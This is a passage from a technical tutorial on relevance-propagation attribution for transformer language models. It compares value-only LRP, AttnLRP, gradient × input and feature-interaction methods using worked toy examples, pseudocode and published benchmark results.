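With $\eta = 10^{-6}$ and a mean square of 1, one millionth of the value remains. Achtibat and colleagues give the loss for the same numbers as 99%, which understates it. They take the corresponding result for standard layer normalisation from earlier work.

Suppose the toy model with "river" and "bank" normalised each embedding before passing it to the attention head. The head would then receive the same vector for "river" however long its embedding was, so scaling the embedding would not change the feature at "bank". Gradient × input would give "river" a score near zero, even though the head copies most of the feature's value from it. In a deeper network the cancellation is incomplete, because each block adds its output to the stream before the next normalisation, but the scores are still distorted.

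Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, identified normalisation and attention heads as the main reasons gradients fail to identify the contributions of a transformer's inputs. For normalisation, they treat the denominator $r(x)$ as a constant. Each output is then its own input multiplied by a constant, so the relevance passes to that input unchanged. The mean subtraction in standard layer normalisation is linear and follows the ε-rule, while the learned shift acts as a bias.

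Because the rule holds the denominator $r(x)$ fixed, it ignores one way a token can weaken a feature. A token that adds a large vector unrelated to the feature raises $r(x)$, which shrinks everything the next block reads. The rule gives the token no negative relevance for this.

### Gated MLPs

Llama and many other current models use an MLP whose hidden layer multiplies two vectors entry by entry:

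$$m = W_{\text{out}}\left[\,\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,\hat{x}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,\hat{x})\,\right]$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the normalised residual stream and $\odot$ is the entry-by-entry product. For one entry $p = ab$, gradient × input gives each factor a relevance of $ab = p$, so the total doubles to $2p$. Along a path through ten gated MLPs, relevance would grow by a factor of 1,024, and the longest paths would dominate the scores.

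The half rule gives each factor half of the relevance:

$$R_a = R_b = \tfrac{1}{2} R_p$$

Achtibat and colleagues prove a general version, in which each of $N$ factors gets $1/N$ of the relevance. One of their arguments uses Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each player with the average of what they add on joining the others. If an absent factor counts as zero, the product is zero until all factors are present, so every factor gets an equal share. The shares do not depend on the sizes of the factors, so $a = 0.1$ and $b = 20$ each get half of the relevance.

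The weak point of this argument is the zero baseline. Suppose a gate is close to 0.1 in every text, and the product varies only because the other factor does. The half rule still gives the gate half the relevance. Both factors are computed from the same $\hat{x}$, so all the relevance returns to the same position. The split can still affect the token scores, because the two factors may depend on parts of $\hat{x}$ that came from different tokens.

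### Running the rules as a modified backward pass

An implementation can apply each rule explicitly, layer by layer, or it can make a few changes to the nonlinear operations and then run an ordinary backward pass. Eberle and colleagues used the backward-pass method in 2023 for an earlier form of LRP. Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP and supplied a full set of proofs that the two methods give the same result.

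Let $\delta_j$ be the gradient that the backward pass has computed at unit $j$, and suppose that relevance at a linear layer's output equals activation times gradient, $R_j = z_j \delta_j$. The chain rule gives $\delta_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\delta_j$ at the input. Multiplying by the input's activation and replacing $\delta_j$ by $R_j / z_j$ gives

$$u_i \delta_i = \sum_j u_i w_{ij}\,\delta_j = \sum_j \frac{u_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

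This is the ε-rule with $\varepsilon = 0$. So if relevance equals activation times gradient at the output of a linear layer, it also does at the input. This equality holds where propagation starts, because the relevance there is $s_t$ and the gradient of $s_t$ with respect to itself is 1.

The nonlinear operations need to preserve the same relation. An activation function and a normalisation both multiply their input by some factor $c$. For SiLU, $c$ is $1/(1+e^{-z})$, the sigmoid of $z$, and for RMSNorm it is $\gamma_i / r(x)$. If the backward pass treats $c$ as a constant, then $\delta_{\text{in}} = c\,\delta_{\text{out}}$, and

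$$\text{in} \cdot \delta_{\text{in}} = \text{in} \cdot c \cdot \delta_{\text{out}} = \text{out} \cdot \delta_{\text{out}}$$

so the relevance is unchanged, as the rules require. For a product, halving the gradient of each factor gives the half rule.

In the pseudocode below, `stop(u)` returns `u` but blocks the gradient. PyTorch calls this operation `detach`.

```
# Replacements in the forward pass (all outputs stay the same)
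silu(z)       = z * stop(sigmoid(z))
rmsnorm(x)    = gamma * x / stop(sqrt(mean(x^2) + eta))
layernorm(x)  = gamma * (x - mean(x)) / stop(sqrt(var(x) + eta)) + beta
product(a, b) = 0.5 * a * b + stop(0.5 * a * b)
# Linear layers and residual additions need no change.
# Attention needs replacements of its own.
```

E = embeddings(tokens)            # track gradients for E
s = feature_value(model(E))       # the starting value
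backpropagate from s
for each token j:
    score[j] = sum over d of E[j, d] * gradient(E)[j, d]
```

The replacements don't change any output of the forward pass, so comparing outputs with the original model's is a quick way to check the implementation. The biases' share of relevance needs no code, because the backward pass never multiplies a bias by its gradient and so leaves that share out.

The procedure never divides by $z_j$, so it also needs no stabiliser. Arras and colleagues consider this an advantage because any value of $\varepsilon$ is somewhat arbitrary and weakens the relevance most where $z_j$ is small. Large contributions of opposite sign can still produce large scores of opposite sign, because the proportional split itself causes this.

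LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?* works through the same derivation for an ungated MLP with SiLU. It computes the constant factor as $\text{SiLU}(z)/(z + \varepsilon)$, which is very close to the sigmoid. The forward function in its sample code returns an undefined variable, so the code needs a small correction before use.

### From embedding entries to one score per token

The backward pass ends with a relevance value for every entry of every embedding, which may be thousands of numbers per token. Individual entries rarely have a meaning of their own, so the usual practice is to add them up:

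$$R_j = \sum_d x^0_{j,d}\,\delta_{j,d}$$

A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the modified gradient. Because this is a sum, the token scores still add up to $s_t$, apart from the biases' shares, and a word's score is the sum of its tokens' scores.

The sign of a token's score shows the direction of its contribution. In the document classifiers of *What is relevant in a text document?* (2017), words with positive scores supported the chosen class and words with negative scores counted against it. For a feature with a positive value, tokens with positive scores raised the value and tokens with negative scores lowered it. Taking absolute values before adding would hide the direction and break conservation. The signed sum can also mislead, because entries with opposite signs cancel. A token with entries of +5 and −4.9 scores only 0.1.

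The same calculation works at any layer, using that layer's activations and gradients. LXT's *Latent Feature Attribution* traces relevance through Llama 3.1 8B for the prompt "I have 5 cats and 3 dogs. My cats love to play with my", starting from the model's score for "dogs". In the first layers, the start-of-text token, "cats" and "dogs" all have visible relevance. In later layers, nearly all the relevance is at the final "my", where the model forms its prediction, and the start token has negative relevance. The plot rescales each layer by its largest score, so colour strength cannot be compared between layers.

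For an internal feature, if the LRP pass stops at layer $\ell$, where it starts, it gives the same score at position $t$ as dot-product attribution. All the relevance at that layer is at position $t$, and its sum over the entries of $h_t$ is $v \cdot h_t$. Relevance moves to earlier tokens only as the pass goes back through the attention layers.

### The Taylor-expansion justification

A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a constant plus a linear term for each input, and each linear term is a natural candidate for that input's contribution to the output. Bach and colleagues considered expanding the whole network at once around a nearby input for which the output is zero, but suitable inputs are hard to find. The closest one may look identical to the original image, and a straight-line search towards an image of another class can end at an input unlike any real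 image.

Expanding each operation separately avoids the search. Achtibat and colleagues write the output of an operation as

$$f_j(u) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,u_i + \tilde{b}_j$$

where $J_{ji}$ is the slope with respect to input $i$ at the reference point, and $\tilde{b}_j$ collects the constant part and the approximation error. Multiplying both sides by $R_j / f_j(u)$ turns the terms of the sum into messages to the inputs, and the last term into a bias share.

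For a linear layer, the expansion is exact at any reference point and gives the ε-rule. For a product $ab$, expanding at the actual values gives two linear terms, each equal to $ab$, so the constant term is $\tilde{b} = -ab$. Splitting the constant term evenly between the two factors leaves each with $ab/2$, which is the half rule.

The argument is less convincing for normalisation. An expansion at the actual activation assigns almost everything to $\tilde{b}_j$, so Achtibat and colleagues expand at zero instead, where each output depends only on its own input. But leaving out the learned constant, the slope there is $1/\sqrt{\eta}$, or 1,000 for $\eta = 10^{-6}$, while the true ratio of output to input is about 1 for an activation with a mean square of 1. The error term must therefore cancel 99.9% of the linear term. The rule can be derived within the framework, but this derivation doesn't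 show that it describes the layer well at realistic activations.

More generally, the Taylor argument leaves the reference point and the treatment of $\tilde{b}_j$ open, and different choices lead to different rules. Conservation does not settle the matter either. The example unit with contributions of 6 and −2, a value of 4 and a relevance of 4 illustrates this:

| Rule | Input contributing 6 | Input contributing −2 | Total |
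|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional split | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Positive contributions only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Positive part doubled, negative part subtracted | 8 | −4 | 4 |
| In proportion to absolute size | 3 | 1 | 4 |

All four conserve relevance. Bach and colleagues use the last one as a counterexample, since it gives positive credit to an input that lowered the value. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. They suggest adding further constraints, for instance that the larger of two positive contributions should never get the smaller share, but these still don't determine the exact values. Even dot-product attribution conserves relevance, because it gives all of $s_t$ to token $t$.

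For a linear unit, we can choose between the rules by setting each input to zero and measuring the change. Removing the first input lowers the value by 6 and removing the other raises it by 2, which exactly matches the proportional split. In a nonlinear network, the measured changes may not match any rule that conserves relevance. In the toy model, the two measured drops add up to more than the feature's value, so any such rule must disagree with at least one of them. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the soundness of LRP's basic assumptions in modern transformers as largely unexamined.

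## Passing relevance through attention

The rules for MLPs, normalisation and residual additions leave relevance at the position where it already is. Only attention can send it to an earlier token. For one head at position $t$,

$$O_{t,p} = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, V_{j,p}, \qquad a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{Z_{t,j}}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{Z_{t,k}}}, \qquad Z_{t,j} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_r Q_{t,r} K_{j,r}$$

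Here $V_j$ is the value vector that the head copies from position $j$, $Z_{t,j}$ is the attention logit, and $Q_t$ and $K_j$ are the query and key, each with $d_{\text{head}}$ entries. An output matrix then writes $O_t$ into the residual stream, and the ε-rule handles this matrix like any other linear layer. The remaining choice is how to divide the relevance of $O_t$ between the values and the queries and keys that set the weights.

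### Treating the attention weights as constants

Ali and colleagues give everything to the values. They hold the weights $a_{t,j}$ fixed, which turns the head into a linear layer, and apply the proportional split:

$$R_{V_{j,p}} = \sum_t \frac{a_{t,j} V_{j,p}}{O_{t,p}}\, R_{O_{t,p}}$$

Value-only LRP, which later papers call CP-LRP, assigns no relevance to queries and keys. Implementing it takes one `stop` around the attention weights, and the backward pass needs slightly less compute because it skips the queries and keys.

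Ali and colleagues argue for the rule on the grounds that it conserves relevance. Gradient × input counts the head's output once through the values, then adds a further term for the queries and keys. For centred inputs, they prove that this extra term is twice the attention-weighted covariance between the logits and the content. The covariance is positive when a head attends most to the tokens whose content supports the feature, so gradient × input assigns too much relevance to such heads.

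In their experiments, the attention rule helped less than the normalisation rule. They started from a text of placeholder tokens, restored the real tokens in order of relevance, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On short film-review sentences, gradient × input scored 0.847. The attention rule alone raised this to 0.855, the normalisation rule alone to 0.907, and both together to 0.908. On full-length reviews, the attention rule alone scored slightly lower than gradient × input (0.911 against 0.920). The attention rule helped more in a second test, which removed the least relevant tokens first and measured the squared change in the model's output. Adding it to the normalisation rule cut the error on the short sentences from 1.78 to 1.56.

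### The source-position split, repeated

Value-only LRP extends the source-position split of a head's output to every layer. For the last attention layer before the feature, the relevance that arrives at position $j$ equals the term $c_{t,j}$ from that split. LRP then starts from that relevance and passes it through the layer below.

Two attention layers with one head each, and no MLPs or normalisation, are enough to show the result. The score of token $j$ is

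$$R_j = [j = t]\; x_j^0 \cdot v \;+\; a^{(1)}_{t,j}\, x_j^0 W^{(1)} \cdot v \;+\; a^{(2)}_{t,j}\, x_j^0 W^{(2)} \cdot v \;+\; \sum_k a^{(2)}_{t,k}\, a^{(1)}_{k,j}\; x_j^0 W^{(1)} W^{(2)} \cdot v$$

where $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ are the two heads' $W_{OV}$ matrices, and $[j = t]$ is 1 for the token at position $t$ and 0 for the others. The last sum covers the chain that defeated the one-step split. In "river, bank", $k$ is the comma and $j$ is "river". If the comma reads "river" with a weight of 0.9 and "bank" reads the comma with a weight of 0.8, then 0.72 of the content of "river" reaches "bank" by this route, and "river" gets the credit for it.

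A deep model has too many such chains to list, but the backward pass computes their sum directly. With the attention weights, normalisation factors and activation factors fixed, the feature's value on this text is a linear function of the embeddings, plus a constant from the biases. In a model without gated MLPs, a token's score is then exactly how much the feature's value would fall in the frozen network if the token's embedding were set to zero. If actually removing the token changes the value by a different amount, the difference comes from frozen quantities that the removal changes.

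### AttnLRP's rules for weights, queries and keys

Achtibat and colleagues object that value-only LRP ignores half of what attention does. In AttnLRP, each product $a_{t,j}V_{j,p}$ follows the half rule, so weights and values share the relevance equally:

$$R_{V_{j,p}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_t \frac{a_{t,j} V_{j,p}}{O_{t,p}}\, R_{O_{t,p}}, \qquad R_{a_{t,j}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_p \frac{a_{t,j} V_{j,p}}{O_{t,p}}\, R_{O_{t,p}}$$

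(The full rules add a small stabiliser to the denominators.) The relevance of the weights then has to pass back through the softmax to the logits. A first-order Taylor expansion at the actual logits gives

$$R_{Z_{t,j}} = Z_{t,j}\left(R_{a_{t,j}} - a_{t,j}\sum_k R_{a_{t,k}}\right)$$

The second term in the brackets accounts for the fact that raising one logit takes weight away from every other position. A token with a positive logit and useless content therefore gets negative relevance here. Finally, each logit is a sum of products $Q_{t,r}K_{j,r}$, so the half rule applies again and splits the logit's relevance equally between the query at position $t$ and the key at position $j$.

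The softmax rule does not conserve relevance among the logits, because the expansion has a constant term that absorbs some of the relevance, as a bias does. Achtibat and colleagues defend this by arguing that the softmax has a default output. When the logits for all $N$ positions are zero, each position still gets a weight of $1/N$, which should not be attributed to any logit.

Earlier variants of LRP assigned all the relevance to the logits, either by passing it straight through the softmax or by spreading the constant term evenly. Both can divide by zero when a logit is zero, the same problem that arises when a bias's share is spread equally. On one Llama 2-7B example, Achtibat and colleagues found scores of up to $10^{15}$ with these rules, compared with a range of −4 to 4 for AttnLRP and value-only LRP.

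As a modified backward pass, both methods are short. The softmax rule turns out to be ordinary gradient × input, so the softmax needs no replacement in AttnLRP:

```
half(u) = 0.5 * u + stop(0.5 * u)

# Value-only LRP
O = stop(softmax(Q K^T / sqrt(d_head))) V

# AttnLRP
O = half( softmax( half(Q K^T / sqrt(d_head)) ) V )
```

### The river and bank example

In the toy model, the feature has a value of 2 at "bank". The residual addition splits this value into 0.5 for the embedding of "bank" and 1.5 for the attention head's output. The head copied all of the 1.5 from "river", with a weight of 0.75.

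With only one attention layer, value-only LRP gives the same scores as the one-step split, 1.5 for "river" and 0.5 for "bank".

AttnLRP sends 0.75 to the value of "river" and 0.75 to the attention weight on "river". The start token supplies no content, so its weight gets nothing. The logit for "river" is 1.10, and the softmax rule gives it

$$1.10 \times (0.75 - 0.75 \times 0.75) = 0.21$$

The start token's logit is zero, so its relevance is zero too. The constant term absorbs the remaining 0.54. The query at "bank" and the key at "river" get 0.10 each, for totals of $0.75 + 0.10 = 0.85$ for "river" and $0.5 + 0.10 = 0.60$ for "bank".

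Gradient × input gives "river" the full 1.5 for its content and adds 0.41 each for the key and the query, without halving any of them. The covariance between logits and content is also 0.41, so the excess has the form Ali and colleagues derived, although the toy inputs are not centred.

| | Value-only LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient × input | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1.50 | 0.85 | 1.91 | 1.5 |
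| bank | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 1.0 |
| absorbed by the constant term | 0 | 0.54 | | |
| total (before rounding) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.82 | 2.5 |

Value-only LRP matches the removal effect for "river" exactly, because the attention weight on a token no longer matters once its content is removed, but it gives "bank" only half of its effect. AttnLRP is too low for both tokens, but its river-to-bank ratio of 1.4 is the closest to the measured 1.5, compared with 3 for value-only LRP and 2.1 for gradient × input. The choice of method here therefore depends on whether an analyst needs the size of an effect or the proportions between tokens.

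No conserving method could match both removal effects, but one could match the Shapley values, which add up to 2. With zeroed embeddings as the baseline, the Shapley values are 1.25 for "river" and 0.75 for "bank". Value-only LRP differs from each of these by 0.25, and AttnLRP differs by 0.40 for "river" and 0.15 for "bank".

AttnLRP's ratio is good partly by coincidence. It halves the contribution of "river" through attention but does not change the 0.5 that "bank" has in its own residual stream, and this offsets the missing credit for steering. In a deeper network the halving compounds, so content that passes through three heads keeps an eighth of its relevance along the value path. Some of the rest returns to the same tokens through the keys, and some is absorbed.

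### Tokens that steer attention without supplying content

A small change to the toy model isolates the effect of "bank" on the attention weights. Suppose the 0.5 in the embedding of "bank" is in a third coordinate that only the query uses. The attention weights stay the same and the head still adds 1.5, but "bank" itself now contributes nothing along $v$. Removing "bank" still lowers the feature's value from 1.5 to 1.0, because the weight on "river" falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

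Value-only LRP gives "bank" a score of exactly zero. AttnLRP gives it 0.10 and gradient × input gives it 0.41, while its measured effect is 0.5. AttnLRP's score is a quarter of the gradient × input score because the half rule applies twice on the path to the query. AttnLRP therefore detects the steering token but understates its effect by a factor of five.

The shortfall grows when attention is more concentrated on one token. If the logit for "river" is 3 instead of 1.10, the weight on "river" is 0.95. Removing "bank" now lowers the feature by 0.90, but AttnLRP assigns "bank" 0.07, less than before. The softmax curve is nearly flat at such weights, so its slope poorly predicts the effect of removing the query. As the weight approaches 1, the slope approaches zero, and the constant term comes to absorb the weight's entire half of the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and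 note that the value path still carries relevance to the source.

An auditor can't conclude from a zero score under value-only LRP that a token had no influence. An instruction might lead the model to attend to one paragraph of a document rather than another. Value-only LRP would credit the paragraph, which supplies the content, even if the feature would never have become active without the instruction. AttnLRP would usually give the instruction some relevance, but a small score would not show that the instruction's influence was small.

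### Dependence on how products are grouped

You et al. raise a more general objection to the half rule: it violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks which compute the same function get the same explanation. For example, a network can compute the product $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$ in different orders. If it computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, the half rule gives 12 to the 4 and 12 to the bracket, which splits into 6 for the 2 and 6 for the 3. If it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$, the 2 gets 12 instead of 6.

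| Factor | $(2 \times 3) \times 4$ | $2 \times (3 \times 4)$ | Effect of setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

AttnLRP's own general rule for $N$ factors would give 8 to each, but only if the network multiplied all three in a single operation.

To test this on real inputs, You and colleagues trained a one-layer attention model without a softmax on the handwritten digits of MNIST. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and fed them in as sequences of 196 pixels. Without a softmax, $(QK^\top)V$ and $Q(K^\top V)$ are equal, so two networks with the same weights give identical outputs even if they compute the product in a different order. Both networks classified 85% of images correctly. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks correlated at only 0.79. Their correlation with leave-one-out scores, computed by zeroing one pixel at a time,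 was 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

Invariance did not guarantee agreement with leave-one-out either. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, gave the same scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. The sign of such correlations needs some caution because the researchers scaled each set of scores to sum to one. If a set has a negative total, this scaling flips the sign of every score in it.

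Ordinary attention has a softmax between its two products, so they can't be regrouped, and the MNIST result doesn't carry over directly. The example still shows where AttnLRP's proportions come from. Attention multiplies queries by keys, then multiplies the result by the values, which is the first bracketing in the table. The values get half the relevance, and the queries and keys share what is left after the softmax. The order of computation determines this split, regardless of the relative importance of steering and content in a given text.

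### Agreement with leave-one-out

The second half of the study compares AttnLRP with value-only LRP in BERT-base, an older 12-layer transformer that reads text in both directions. You et al. used two published versions, one fine-tuned to classify short film-review sentences (SST) and one for full-length reviews (IMDB). They hid one token at a time with the attention mask and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. For each text, they correlated these changes with each method's scores, then averaged the correlations over the dataset.

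| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Value-only LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers and uses nothing else. Skipping the softmax more than doubled the agreement on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. You et al. suggest that token contributions overlap more in longer texts.

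They also skipped the softmax in only some layers. On SST, skipping it in one layer at a time helped most in layer 10, where the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.32, and didn't help in layers 1 and 12. Skipping it in layers 7 to 12 gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than skipping it in all twelve. The paper concludes from this that the softmax rule does the most damage in middle and late layers.

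The IMDB figures don't support that conclusion, since the differences are small and in the opposite direction. Skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while skipping it in the first seven raised it to 0.30.

One of the paper's two explanations for the softmax rule's errors is that LRP spreads relevance over a uniform attention pattern, even though that pattern reflects a default and not evidence from the input. This explanation fits AttnLRP poorly, because AttnLRP's rule multiplies by the logit and so gives almost no relevance to logits near zero.

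The other explanation, error from the linear approximation, is easier to confirm. Suppose both logits in the toy model were 10. The weights would be 0.5 each, and the head's output would be 1. The softmax rule would then assign +2.5 to the logit for "river" and −2.5 to the logit for the start token, but setting either logit to zero would change the output by only 1. The signs are right, but the sizes are too large because the rule extends a local slope far beyond the range where it holds.

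### The case for including the softmax

Achtibat and colleagues tested much larger models and found evidence to the contrary. When they replaced only the attention rules of value-only LRP with their own in Llama 2-7B, the faithfulness score rose by about a fifth on both text datasets. Their test removes tokens cumulatively in order of relevance, so it depends only on how a method ranks them. Correlation with leave-one-out also depends on the sizes of the relevance scores, and the toy example shows that the two criteria can favour different methods.

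The BERT study also included a removal test of this kind, with mixed results. It measured the gap between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first, where a larger gap is better. AttnLRP scored higher on SST (0.83 to 0.79), and value-only LRP scored higher on IMDB (6.75 to 6.36). Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out effects scored lower than both methods, with 0.78 on SST and 3.14 on IMDB. Single removals are therefore an imperfect standard, since when two tokens carry the same information, removing only one of them can have little effect.

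In an example from Achtibat and colleagues, Llama 2-7B read part of an article on Mount Everest and answered a question about how high an expedition had climbed in 1922. AttnLRP gave its highest score to the token with the correct figure, while value-only LRP concentrated on the start token and highlighted irrelevant words such as "attracts". However, a single plausible heatmap is weak evidence that the scores are faithful.

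Their remaining argument is that value-only LRP gives queries and keys no relevance by construction, so it cannot show that a neuron or feature mattered because it directed attention. For vision transformers, however, they found little difference between value-only LRP and the softmax rule, and they recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters.

The two methods were tested on different models with different measures, and neither was tested with an internal feature as the starting value. Value-only LRP is the safer choice for tracing where content came from, because each of its scores has a definite meaning in the frozen network. AttnLRP is needed to also trace why the model read from that place. Running both takes little compute, and a token whose score differs sharply between them is a good candidate for a removal test.

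### Relevance for positions

Queries and keys depend on a token's position as well as its identity. For instance, a head that always attends to the previous token may do so purely because of that token's position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) proposes assigning relevance to position separately, by treating the input as token-position pairs with a separate positional entry for each layer that uses positional encoding.

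The rules depend on how the model encodes position. Some models add a learned position vector $P_i$ to the token embedding $E_i$, and there the ε-rule splits each entry in proportion to its two parts:

$$R_{P_i} = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R_{P_i + E_i}$$

Without this step, the token scores leave out the position vector's share. In DeiT, a family of image transformers, that share was 9% to 22% of the total, depending on model size.

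Llama and many other current models use rotary encodings instead, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. AttnLRP treats the rotation as a fixed linear layer and passes all the relevance on to the unrotated query or key, so nothing is lost. Bakish and colleagues instead treat the rotation as a second factor in a product and credit position $i$ with half of the relevance at its rotated query and key:

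$$R_{\text{pos},i} = \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{Q}_i} + \tfrac{1}{2} R_{\tilde{K}_i}$$

A third scheme, ALiBi, adds a term to each logit that depends on the distance $i - j$. The proportional split works badly here because it can produce large shares with opposite signs. When position 100 attends to position 99, for example, the split divides a distance of 1 into shares of 100 and −99. The formula in the paper also omits the minus sign, so its shares would not add up to 1.

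To show that existing methods can fail, Bakish and colleagues construct a model whose queries, keys and values ignore the tokens, so that the output depends only on distance. LRP gives every token a score of zero. However, their calculation leaves out the softmax. With it, the weights would sum to one, and because every position would supply the same value, the output would not depend on position and the scores of zero would be correct.

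The experimental results give better support for adding positional relevance. Bakish and colleagues restored tokens in order of relevance and measured the area under the resulting performance curve. For Llama 2-7B fine-tuned on film reviews, adding positional relevance to AttnLRP raised the area from 0.779 to 0.796. For Llama 3-8B, it raised the area from 0.365 to 0.377 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.559 to 0.562 on predicting the next token. A companion measure, the squared error in the model's output, fell by about 15%, 8% and 3% in the same three settings. Positional relevance alone, with no credit for the tokens' content, came close to AttnLRP and sometimes beat it.

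That last result is surprising, and some of the gain could come from how the method collects relevance rather than from position itself. The positional entries sit at every layer, so they collect relevance from queries and keys before it reaches the embeddings. They may partly record which positions the model was using in its middle layers. The method also discards negative contributions before adding up the entries. In an ablation on the film reviews, removing the separate sinks for each layer cut the area from 0.796 to 0.759, below plain AttnLRP.

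Dropping the negative part of the relevance when tracing a feature hides which tokens suppressed it. A combined score also mixes a word's influence with that of its position, and deleting the word tests both at once. Reporting the two influences separately avoids this problem.

### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic take a different approach to the steering problem. They give queries and keys their own explanation and no share of the token scores. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which map how features inside a model influence one another, had frozen the attention weights, as value-only LRP does. The researchers report that this made the graphs useless for many prompts. For example, given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends in a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5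 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traced this output to the earlier "Sally" but didn't show why the model had read from that token.

Their method starts from the logit, which is linear in the activation at each of the two positions. Writing both activations as sums of SAE latents and multiplying out gives

$$Z_{t,j} \propto \sum_{k,m} f_k(x_t)\, f_m(x_j)\; d_k^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_m \;+\; \text{terms with biases and reconstruction errors}$$

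where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at the reading position and one at the source. A second calculation, the head loading, shows how much each head contributed to a link between two features, so the analyst knows which heads' logits to examine.

For Aunt Sally, the important heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues tested this by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in these heads' key computation. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. The word "Aunt" had helped direct the heads' attention to "Sally", an influence that value-only LRP cannot capture.

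This effect required intervening on between 3% and 10% of all heads. When the other heads' attention was frozen, fewer than half as many heads were enough, which suggests that later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. The same compensation could make a steering token look unimportant in a leave-one-out test.

A second case separates content from steering more clearly. The model outputs "yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "no" when asked whether it is red. The features behind both answers drew strongly on the "banana" token, so the value path traced back to the same source, but different heads carried the information. One set attended to "banana" when the colour matched and another when it did not. The relevant feature pairs joined a colour at the reading position to "banana" at the source. Replacing the "yellow" feature with "red" in these heads' queries was enough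 to change the answer from yes to no.

Working with pairs avoids the half rule's arbitrary division of credit. In the toy model, the whole logit of 1.10 comes from one pair, the second coordinate of "bank" and the first coordinate of "river". The method would assign all the credit to that pair, which suits an effect that needs both tokens. However, it produces a long list of pairs for each head instead of one score per token, and the latents in a pair may themselves depend on earlier tokens.

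The method also explains attention logits rather than attention weights. A position can get a large weight because its own logit is high or because the others are low, and Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the features that lowered the other logits. Rotary encodings complicate this further by making the logit depend on positions that the residual stream does not record.

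## Starting the backward pass at an internal feature

Researchers developed LRP to explain a network's outputs, but the same propagation rules can explain an internal feature. A language model's score for a candidate next token is the dot product of the final layer's normalised activation at the last position and a vector specific to that token. An internal feature's value is also a dot product, but it uses another vector $v$, an earlier layer $\ell$ and possibly another position $t$. The analyst still has to choose which number to start the backward pass from and what to compare it with, and these choices change what the input tokens' relevance scores mean.

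### From the feature to the tokens

The forward pass can stop at layer $\ell$, since later layers have no influence on the feature. The dot product $s_t = v \cdot h_t$ is a linear layer with one output, so the proportional split gives each entry of the activation its own term of the sum:

$$R_{t,d} = v_d\, h_{t,d}, \qquad R_{i,d} = 0 \;\text{ for } i \neq t$$

In the modified backward pass, this means setting the gradient to $v$ at position $t$ and to zero at every other position. The pass then follows the same rules as when it starts from an output.

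The example code in LXT starts from the model's largest output score, and replacing that score with $v \cdot h_t$ adapts the code to a feature. That version of the library passes relevance itself backwards, so the code starts the pass with the score. The gradient version starts with 1 and multiplies by the embedding at the end. It is easy to start the gradient version with $s_t$ by mistake, which multiplies every token score by $s_t$ and reverses all the signs if the feature's value is negative.

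### Probes and latents as starting values

For a linear probe, the pass should start from the logit $w \cdot h_t + b$, not the probability. The rule for activation functions passes relevance through unchanged, which can give scores the wrong sign when applied to the sigmoid that turns the logit into a probability. If two tokens contribute +1 and −3 to a logit of −2, the probability is 0.12. Splitting 0.12 in proportion to the contributions gives −0.06 and +0.18, so the token that raised the probability gets the negative score. An ordinary gradient through the sigmoid keeps the signs right but multiplies all the scores by $p(1-p)$. This factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so the same evidence would get scores 25 times smaller in the text where the probe is more confident.

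An SAE compares each latent's pre-activation, $z_k = w_{\text{enc},k} \cdot h_t + b_k$, with a threshold. If the latent is active, its value equals the pre-activation, and the backward pass can start from either. If it is inactive, its value and gradient are both zero. A pass that starts from the value then returns zero for every token, even if several tokens raised the pre-activation without bringing it over the threshold, or one token suppressed it.

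Starting from the pre-activation shows which tokens supported a latent even when it is inactive. In the toy model with "river" and "bank", value-only LRP gave 1.5 to "river" and 0.5 to "bank". Suppose an SAE latent reads the same direction with a bias of −2.5. Its pre-activation is −0.5, half a unit below the threshold, so the latent stays at zero, but the trace still returns 1.5 and 0.5.

For a latent that a TopK SAE did not select, a better starting value is the difference between its pre-activation and that of the weakest selected latent, because the scores will then show which tokens contributed more to the selected latent than to the unselected one.

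An inactive feature matters when its inactivity helps explain the model's behaviour. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes how features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why a model invents facts about someone, we have to explain why the "can't answer" features stayed off. But a model may have tens of millions of inactive features, so the analyst has to choose which to trace. The researchers compared prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an unknown "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

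### Biases and baselines

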